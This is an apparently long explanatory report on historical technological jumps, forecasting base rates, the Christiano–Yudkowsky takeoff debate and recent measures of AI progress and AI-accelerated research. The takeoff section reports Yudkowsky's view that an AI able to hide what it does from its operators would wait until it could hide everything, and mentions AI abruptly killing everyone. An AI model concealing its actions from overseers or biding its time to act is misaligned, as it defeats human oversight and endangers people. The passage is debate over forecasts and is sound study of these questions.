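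Even that improvement may not have been a jump, because syphilis treatment had been improving rapidly for decades. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug introduced in 1910, had replaced mercury, which poisoned many patients and did not clearly help. Syphilis also killed slowly. According to *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968-2015* (Peterman and Kidd, 2019), untreated syphilis killed about 10% of the people who had it, over a period of up to 40 years. Many of the people dying in any given year had therefore caught it long before, so even a perfect treatment for new infections would have taken decades to have its full effect on deaths.

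Whitney's cotton gin is a more doubtful case. AI Impacts' best estimate is a moderate but not robust jump of 10 to 25 years. *The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, contrasts the 50 pounds of cotton the gin could clean in a day with the hours it took to clean a single pound by hand. That comparison makes Whitney's gin look more revolutionary than it was, because people had been using simpler gins for centuries. Some growers were still using other methods sixty years after Whitney's invention.

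Annual American cotton production grew from two million pounds to more than sixty million within about a decade, and passed 500 million in the 1830s, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*. The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* recounts that the boom greatly expanded slavery and contributed to the expulsion of Native Americans from their land. Grace, however, found that production seemed to be growing just as fast before the gin as after it. Growth might have stalled without the gin, so it may still have been important, but there is no jump in the production figures to attribute to it. Better evidence may be slow to arrive, because very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself, according to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a conference abstract.

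AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in the amount of data a link can carry multiplied by the distance it can carry it. It also finds none in the total capacity of transatlantic cables since 1956, although engineers switched from copper to optical fibre during that period. The telegraph's two jumps, among the largest on record, were in a narrower measure, the speed of short messages across the Atlantic.

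Particle accelerators progressed smoothly too. The researchers checked particle energy, the energy available in collisions, and the Lorentz factor, which measures how close the particles come to the speed of light. None of the three jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress at once.

An invention can therefore change the world without appearing as a jump. It may continue a trend that was already steep, as penicillin did. It may take decades to be adopted, so that its benefits are spread over many years of data. Its main advantage may be something the metric doesn't measure, such as making a treatment tolerable enough for patients to finish. An invention's social effects also depend on the circumstances in which it is used. The cotton gin mattered as much as it did because there was land to seize, enslaved people whom planters could force to work it, and textile mills ready to buy the cotton.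 Conversely, the Paris Gun was 227 years ahead of the trend but had little military use.

### Jumps and changes of pace

The clearest rate change in the collection followed the printing press, when the doubling time of Western Europe's book output fell from 104 years to 43. AI Impacts also measured a jump in book output at about that time, but it was not much bigger than other jumps in nearby centuries.

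Land speed records accelerated even more sharply. They had recently been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, but just after the first jet-propelled car set a record, they began to rise by 164 miles an hour each year, about 90 times as fast. A forecaster who looked only for discontinuities would have missed this acceleration, because the fast records came so close together that none was far from a single straight line drawn from the first record to the latest.

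In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, a lead of about 300 miles an hour at the old rate of 16 miles an hour per year. Afterwards the record rose by an average of 129 miles an hour each year. The superconductor of 1987 also began a period of faster progress.

Technological progress can accelerate without a clear starting point. According to *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, a forum post that collects the case summaries, the longest bridge span grew by an average of 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterward, with no obvious turning point.

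Grace counted relatively sharp rate changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. Only 20 of the 38 trends had any discontinuities, so at most six of the other 23 did. If the relationship is real, a discontinuity is a warning that more fast progress may follow. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the relationship probably comes from the method. When a metric suddenly starts to rise faster, its next records will tend to be ahead of the old trend, and the formula may count one of them as a discontinuity.

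A jump does not guarantee lasting acceleration either. The pyramids reached their greatest height within about a century, and then progress almost stopped for four thousand years. After the Great Eastern, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

### Which metrics jump

AI Impacts' classification by type of metric gives these results:

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Total jumps | Large jumps |
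|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Product features jumped more often than technical features (13 of 16 versus 4 of 8), which is suggestive, but the numbers are small. If both types were equally likely to jump, product features would have a lead at least this large by chance about 13% of the time. That calculation also treats the trends as independent, although four of the 38 are different measures of tall structures and three concern speed across the Atlantic.

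The difference in the number of jumps is larger, with 4.6 per trend for product features and 1.0 for technical features. Object size was especially erratic, with more than five jumps per trend. One possible reason is that a single customer or ambitious engineer can decide to build something enormous, but can't make a superconductor work at a higher temperature just by deciding to. For example, Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the steamship Great Eastern largely because he thought it was a good idea.

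Discontinuities were also more common in trends that changed shape. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. Trends that kept one shape were about half as likely to have any. The difference may reflect the difficulty of extrapolating an irregular trend as much as the technology behind it.

### Selection and errors

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump, but that share is only a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for abrupt cases. The researchers examined some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Selection may also distort the comparison between types of metric. If people are better at noticing jumps in products than in laboratory measurements, the product trends they suggest will contain more jumps even if products are no more likely to jump.

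The data come from sources of uneven quality, including many Wikipedia lists, and AI Impacts expects its pages to contain many minor errors. For example, its summary dates the printing press to 1492, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* also gives a date of around 1439, and the World Economic Forum (2024) gives 1450. One sentence about tall structures dates the Washington Monument to 1889, the year of the Eiffel Tower, but workers finished the monument on 6 December 1884, according to The Architecture Professor's *3.7. France's Bid to Recapture the Tallest Building Record* (2021). Since January 2023, the telecommunications page has carried a notice of uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks the page's conclusion probably still holds.

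The forum post gives the growth in the brightness of artificial light after 1943 as about 190% a year, while Grace gives 90%. The difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the numbers, because over 65 years the first rate implies a gain about a trillion times greater than the second. Somebody may have recorded a yearly multiplication by 1.9, which is 90% growth, as growth of 190%.

None of these mistakes changes which events count as large robust jumps. Grace would not be surprised if further checking added or removed one or two of the ten, but would be surprised if it changed more than three. Her confidence applies only to the measurements, and she used her own judgment to decide which jumps were robust.

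## How far past technologies can guide expectations about AI

AI Impacts' case studies yield several rates for large robust jumps, each suited to a different question. A forecaster who uses the wrong rate can make a jump in AI look nearly impossible or nearly certain.

### From case studies to probabilities

Grace gives four main figures:

| Large robust jumps | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|
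| 0.1% a year | How likely is one metric to jump in a given period? |
| 32% of trends | How likely is it that a metric has jumped at some point in its recorded history? |
| 1.4% of new data points | How likely is the next record to be a jump? |
| 14% of total progress | How likely is a metric to pass a particular level in a jump? |

At 0.1% a year, the chance that one metric jumps within 20 years is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. But AI researchers track many metrics, and with 50 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one jumps in that time is about 63%. The same rate can therefore support both a forecast that some AI benchmark will probably jump and a forecast that a particular one probably won't.

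Counting by records gives a chance of about 97% for a benchmark that gets a new record every month, because it will have 240 records in 20 years, each with a 1.4% chance of being a jump. Neither 2% nor 97% is a sensible forecast for such a benchmark. The yearly rate comes partly from technologies whose records were decades or centuries apart, and AI moves much faster. But a metric with monthly records usually improves in small steps, so each record is less likely to be a century ahead of the trend.

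The 14% figure is the most relevant to whether human-level AI will arrive in a jump. Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 100 and jumps once, from 60 to 74. A target picked at random then has a 14% chance of falling inside the jump, however few jumps there are per century.

The estimate also depends on how the trends are averaged. Grace calculated jumps per year for each trend separately and then averaged the results, so a short trend counts as much as a long one. If one metric jumped once in 100 years and another never jumped in 4,900 years, her method gives 0.5% a year. Pooling the years gives one jump in 5,000 years, or 0.02% a year.

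All these figures are loose upper bounds for an ordinary technology because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. According to a comment on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, people suggested cases, and the researchers dropped the unpromising ones before measuring the rest. The 32% is therefore the share of strong candidates that passed the final test. The bounds also apply only to a technology about which nothing else is known, so someone with a good reason to think AI is unusually prone to jumps can use a higher figure.

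### Less selected samples

Sempere's Wikipedia list gives a fairer starting point. He guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gave 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to 10%.

Sempere's yearly rate depends heavily on the date he counts from. The average wait from a technology's first mention to its first big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. The average fell to 88 years, or about 1% a year, when he left out printing and counted from 1750 or from the technology's own beginning. If a technology has a 10% chance of being the kind that jumps, and a 1% yearly chance of jumping if it is, its chance of a jump over 20 years is 1.8%. That is close to the 2% from AI Impacts' rate, but the agreement is weak evidence because Sempere had to guess how many of his cases AI Impacts would accept.

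For AI he raised the two numbers to 30% and 2% a year, which come to about 10% over 20 years. He admits he had no principled way to make this adjustment. One reason he gives for the increase is that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, may have been a jump, though readers objected that it had followed an existing trend.

Studies of technology costs use samples that were not selected for jumps. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected costs and production volumes for 62 technologies. They used six formulas to forecast costs from earlier dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage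 each year, did almost as well. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, by about 2.5% a year on the study's logarithmic measure.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, and tested this model on 53 technologies. In its simplest form, the typical error is:

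typical error = s × √(h + h²/m)

Here s is the size of the random yearly change, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h under the root reflects surprises that accumulate after the forecast, and h²/m reflects error in the estimated trend. If costs vary randomly by about 10% a year and the forecaster estimates the trend from five past changes, the typical error after ten years is a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 1.5 for twenty past changes. Farmer and Lafond also let one year's surprise carry over into the next, which widens the range further.

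So simple trend rules do help predict costs a decade ahead, though it would not be surprising if the actual cost were half the forecast. These studies are less informative about the arrival of new technologies. They include only technologies that people made for long enough to leave a cost record, and a product's cost may fall on trend even when its abilities have jumped.

### The argument for gradual arrival

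Base rates describe a typical technology, and much of the debate is about whether AI is one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the gradualist side to the economist Robin Hanson. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived and extended Hanson's position in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". His main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued with Hanson a decade earlier. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay's arguments in writing in 2021.

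"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% when he wrote. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
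2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. People will see the gains coming and invest heavily, so large improvements won't be left lying around for one project to collect.
4. The effects of AI will therefore pass through intermediate levels on the way up.

The third premise is about competition. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform it. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano added that the more people have searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better there. He considers this a strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

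Gradual progress can still be very fast, so a "slow takeoff" does not mean decades of adjustment. Christiano describes a point at which AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the remaining ones would fit into a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports a similar forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

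### The argument for a jump

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but thinks this implies very little. Somebody looking back can always find a precursor, but it matters only if it had a comparable effect, and he thinks it often doesn't. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that some processes have thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after ten thousand generations. If each leads to 1.001, they become about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could behave like this, so that a small gain in ability makes the difference between improvements that die out and improvements that compound. He also expects a threshold in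 behaviour, because an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that was sure of hiding everything could act.

The step from apes to humans is one piece of evidence for sudden jumps. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours and have much of the same structure, yet chimpanzees have far less than a third of our technology. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the inference as the idea that intelligence has a "secret sauce" that, once found, makes progress fast. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology or science. A process can improve smoothly at what it selects for while another ability jumps suddenly, and AI developers will select for usefulness directly.

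Yudkowsky answers that the leap to human intelligence shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an animal adapted to a few ancestral tasks into one that could build nuclear plants. AI developers might come across a similar change in design. Christiano gives a reason AI could be different, but Yudkowsky is right that it does not show that intermediate designs exist or that developers will find them first.

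Christiano thinks self-improving AI will overtake human researchers at about the point where it improves as fast as they do, when its ability might double in a year. He sees no reason for it to remain behind until its ability is doubling every ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when the two rates are equal.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether weak AI will be put to use. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep it from doing much for the economy, so that growth continues at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. Christiano concedes that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people cannot or will not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day start. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on adoption, because the more laboratories use each new system as it appears, the less unused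 ability can build up.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each complain that the other's view is hard to test. Christiano says Yudkowsky calls past events surprising for gradualists without making predictions of his own. Yudkowsky says the milestones Christiano expects before a takeoff could be reached in many ways that have no bearing on his conclusion. Both complaints are fair, and they help explain why several more years of AI progress might not settle the disagreement.

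### Reasons for expecting a jump, tested on old cases

AI Impacts collected eleven reasons why AI progress might jump and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. For several of these reasons, a historical case shows the proposed mechanism working or failing to work.

**Thresholds in usefulness.** Smooth technical progress may suddenly become valuable, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. In response, AI Impacts imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed might jump while value for money would not. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since explosive power per kilogram jumped enormously with no clear gain per dollar. But Grace found only three metrics that took account of cost, and jumps in them would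 have been hard to detect, so there is little historical evidence either way.

If a machine can replace people only once it matches them at every part of a job, it will be far better than them at some parts by then. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was a jump of this kind, because aeroplanes were fast but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range. AI Impacts objects that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers do with satellite navigation. It grants that some strengths can't be used this way. A human driver cannot use the speed of a computer that thinks quickly but drives badly, just as a ship could not use the speed of an aeroplane.

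The intercontinental missile also had to reach a threshold range, and forecasters who tracked rockets separately could have anticipated its jump. The equivalent for AI would be to track each ability a system needs for a job, instead of waiting for the first system that can do the whole job.

If a modest increase in brain size made humans so much more capable than apes, adding computing power to an AI might bring outsized gains. AI Impacts replies that developers would already have used such a cheap way to improve performance. The Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, shows that an opportunity to scale up can go unused for a while. But the ship lost money, so it isn't evidence that profitable opportunities go unused. The Manhattan Project is a better precedent, because spending rose suddenly once physicists realised that a bomb was possible. A similar jump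 in AI would require a similarly late discovery or a project far larger than its rivals.

Intelligence might depend on a single idea that nobody has had yet. In superconductivity, physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out temperatures above about 30 K, until researchers tried ceramics and the record passed 90 K within about a year. So a single line of discovery can make a whole range of performance possible. AI Impacts argues that this is rare, since people have discovered many simple things and few have caused jumps. Using a list of scientific breakthroughs, Grace estimates that about 70 in the twentieth century were as important as high-temperature superconductivity, though most of them probably gave nobody an immediate new capability.

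One argument for expecting a jump in AI progress is that developers can run many copies of an AI once they have trained it. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software, and that a new audio player usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. The same objection applies to the argument that a company with enough computing power to train an AI could run vast numbers of them. The printing press suddenly made copying books cheaper, and its clearest effect on book production was faster growth. Copying would still greatly magnify a jump that had some other cause.

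A new kind of machine may perform well from the outset on a measure that did not exist before. Aeroplane width, for example, started at 40 feet rather than growing gradually from the width of an atom. AI Impacts doubts that this happens with measures people care about, because some older and broader measure would have to jump too. But its own data include such a case, in which the transatlantic telegraph, a new kind of technology, produced a jump in the older measure of message speed.

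Machines might become much more valuable when they go from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts replies that people differ widely in skill and that machines will overtake them at different times in different tasks. Chess supports this reply, because computer ratings rose smoothly. The most noticeable departure from the trend, in 2007 or 2008, was equivalent to only about four or five years of progress.

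**Self-improvement.** AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common and rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything around them. Someone who expects self-improving AI to be an exception needs a model with measured quantities. The nuclear chain reaction is the obvious precedent for an exception, but it was probably not the main reason nuclear weapons brought such a large jump in explosive power.

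AI Impacts also considered AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games, as possible evidence that AI progress already comes in sudden jumps. It had not investigated the claim, and thought one case among many areas of AI would prove little anyway.

Many of these replies rely on the outdated premise that jumps are extremely rare, so a mechanism that operates often cannot be causing many of them. The AI Impacts article, published in February 2018 and last updated in May 2020, still mentions only about five verified jumps of more than ten years. Grace's finished count includes 15 events that produced robust jumps of that size. The replies about usefulness and copying are stronger because they do not depend on the count.

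### Patterns around major advances

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked at what tends to happen before and after a major new capability appears. He noticed four patterns, but acknowledges that he did not rigorously check how widely they hold.

The first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. The bomber that first crossed the Atlantic non-stop barely made it, and its builders had given up nearly everything else for range. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser partly because his rivals were attempting more practical designs, which were harder. Progress then often speeds up, since a crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Nuclear weapons went from 25 kilotons to 25 megatons in less than ten years, and over the same period engineers fitted a 15-kiloton weapon into an artillery shell. But computer hardware has improved at a remarkably steady rate through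 several changes of technology.

Korzekwa also found that rapid but little-known progress usually comes before a major advance, and that counting this progress often shrinks or eliminates the apparent jump. Experts also tend to disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted it was only good for surface infections while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain were developing it as an injection.

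If AI follows these patterns, the first version of an important ability will be poor, will improve quickly and will appear while experts are still arguing about the method. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the first pattern because it was devastating from the start. Korzekwa attributes this partly to economics, since the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb cost roughly a billion dollars, which gave the designers a strong incentive to skip the usual useless prototype. The laser had at least as great a physical advantage over earlier light sources, but experiments were cheap, and the first laser had little practical use.

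Readers objected to Korzekwa's choice of cases because he drew heavily on AI Impacts' search for jumps, which leaves out technologies that developed more steadily, such as computers, guns and mobile phones. Korzekwa largely agrees, although his sample does include penicillin, which turned out not to be a jump. He adds that there may never be a clear "first version" of an AI that changes the world. Another reader suggested that AI might progress as ships and buildings did, mainly by making existing things bigger. Korzekwa thinks this is less likely, because the AI abilities that people worry about are worth much more than a tall building.

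A more hostile critic argued that anyone can find a smooth curve in history by choosing the metric and time window afterwards. On this view, a physicist in the early twentieth century could have worked out how powerful a nuclear bomb could be from the masses of atoms, though not from a century of data on explosives. That is true of nuclear energy, but nobody has a comparable physical theory of intelligence. Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens, and that exceptions with identifiable causes are a reason for more concern about AI.

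A related objection in the comments on Sempere's study is that progress can look smooth to the few specialists who follow a metric and sudden to everyone else. Although European ships had improved gradually for centuries, their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. A government that plans to react when AI becomes obviously important therefore needs to know how much warning it will get, and smooth progress in a laboratory's records does not guarantee any.

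### AI as a general-purpose technology

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy and changes how other work is done, as steam and electricity did. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that AI fits this pattern in most of its uses but also carries a risk of catastrophe comparable to that of nuclear weapons. He compares it with seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed all of them. This is only partly reassuring, because if an upheaval had ended civilisation, nobody would be around to record it.

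Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI is still following the older pattern:

- Simple scaling models, which predict performance from the resources that go into training, continue to work.
- AI systems do not substantially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm.
- Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
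- Labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, and are not overwhelmed within months.

Makrehchi found in 2025 that scaling models still predicted performance reasonably well and that most of the economic value came from familiar uses such as programming and customer support. He weighed these findings against the surprising range of tasks that large models could do and how fast the models spread. The tests cover useful things to watch, but he sets no numerical thresholds, so two people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether AI had passed.

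The tests can also conflict. Scaling models might keep predicting performance accurately while AI systems took over more and more of the research, so AI would pass the first test and fail the second. Adoption could lag behind both, as it did with electricity, and economic figures would then look ordinary for some time after AI's abilities were no longer ordinary.

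## Checking AI's own progress for jumps

The formula for years ahead of trend works on AI performance records, some of which go back forty years, as well as on records for ships and bridges.

### Chess, image recognition and Go

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has played chess programs against one another since the 1980s and published their ratings. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the top rating between 1984 and 2018. The list covers programs that people could buy and run on ordinary computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

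AlexNet changed its field far more than any single chess program did. Three researchers at the University of Toronto entered this neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, this 9.4-point improvement would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead, or about four if progress is measured in percentage changes. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years, although two earlier contests are very little data for a trend. This modest jump was still enough to lead nearly everyone in image recognition to switch to neural networks within a few years.

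When DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in 2015, the company said people had thought this was at least a decade away. That shows how wrong the forecasts were, but not how far AlphaGo was from the trend in Go ratings.

Computing power makes the second quantity hard to measure. DeepMind rated AlphaGo at 3,140 when it ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, against 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best rival program. With 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181. Its lead was therefore about 1,200 points or about 250, depending on the hardware. Even the smaller figure doesn't account for the computing power DeepMind used to train the program. The larger lead is the better measure of what machines could do in 2015, but a figure closer to the smaller one better reflects how much the ideas had improved.

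### A worked example from Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this exercise better than any one test because it combines many. Its record rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. The record reached 136.6 in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). That gain of 6.6 points would have taken 2.0 years at the earlier rate. It took about 0.2 years, so the jump was 1.8 years.

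This is tiny by historical standards. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years, and the telegraph cable of 1858 was more than a thousand times as far ahead of its trend. But a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required a score of about 164, which no model reached until 2026. AI Impacts chose its threshold for technologies with decades or centuries of records. Here, that threshold would count only a model that skipped two years of very fast progress in one release. A series of three and a half years needs a shorter unit, such as months ahead of trend.

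The 1.8-year figure is also shaky, because the past rate is based on only two records, fifteen months apart. Epoch AI fitted a line to more models and estimated that the top score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies a rate of nearly 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate, the September step was only about 0.6 years ahead.

The growth after the jump of September 2024 matters more than the jump itself. If progress had returned to 3.3 points a year, the record would have been about 143 in September 2026. It was 167, after two years of growth at 14 to 15 points a year, so the rate of progress had changed. The old trend would have reached 167 in about 2035, which means AI was nine years ahead of it in September 2026. The jump accounted for less than two of those years.

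Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also checked whether the acceleration shows up elsewhere. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. Testing on data left out of the fit is a useful safeguard because a flexible enough curve can fit almost any history, as the hyperbola for ship sizes did.

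### Why single benchmarks leap

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the same standard setup. On the day of Astra's result, the same model also scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with a setup that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's working memory.

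The formula doesn't help here, because a score that has barely risen above zero has no meaningful past rate. This is common because people who write benchmarks pick problems that current models fail, so the scores start at zero and don't measure anything the models learn before they can solve the first problem. Epoch AI's index stayed close to its existing slope over the same months.

Scoring rules can turn steady improvement into a leap as well. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right:

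| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model must get all of them right. Improving the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 80% raises its success rate on the whole task from about 0.1% to only 11%. Improving it from 80% to 95% on each step then raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

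This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent" abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, listed abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring made these abilities seem to appear suddenly. More than 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests came from two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden improvement became smooth.

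Schaeffer's group was right that AI progress looks smoother on measures that give partial credit. But when only a complete answer is useful, as with a bank transfer that fails if one digit is wrong, usefulness does arrive suddenly. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody knows what score a given ability requires.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 suggest that nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear as a model's log-perplexity falls. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models became formidable at mathematics and hacking. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist,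 says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects new ones between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids the floor and ceiling of any one test by putting easy and hard tasks on the same scale. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three sets of tasks. The shortest are software chores that take a person about a second, and the longest are research problems on which experts can spend eight hours. METR measured each task's difficulty by how long human experts took, then estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

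How fast these estimates are doubling depends on where the trend begins. METR's update of January 2026 gives three answers from one set of models:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times |

METR's original estimate of the doubling time, from 2025, was seven months. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. All of these estimates have the pace picking up after 2023, but by different amounts. Because the growth compounds, the gap between their projections becomes very large within a couple of years.

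Individual models have not jumped far from the trend. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, a little over one doubling in 73 days. That rise is about a month ahead of the 89-day doubling trend and about six months ahead of the 196-day one.

The horizon also depends on the success rate required, so a model can set a record at one rate without improving on older models at another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 managed tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, which was no better than older models.

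METR is now running out of hard tasks. Once a model solves nearly everything in the suite, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the longest problems, and one lucky success moves the estimate by hours. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. In the spring of 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which doesn't show whether that model was on the trend or well above it. A jump in the second half of 2026 could have gone undetected by this measure.

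### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

The theory of self-improving AI predicts a change in the rate of progress, so the recent acceleration has prompted a search for its cause. The cause matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks this threshold into two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI's work is the reason, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

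The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, figures on computing power and code, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about fifteen of the staff. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

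METR's main public evidence is a graph of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits METR's overall judgment that the pace of progress is roughly double what it was from March 2024 to October 2025. By the measure used for older technologies, a year at double speed puts a company one year ahead of its previous trend.

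The unreleased models affect this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models.

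METR looked for causes of the acceleration other than AI. It is confident that computing power did not start growing faster. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The staff told METR that AI helps mostly by assisting researchers and only a little by working alone.

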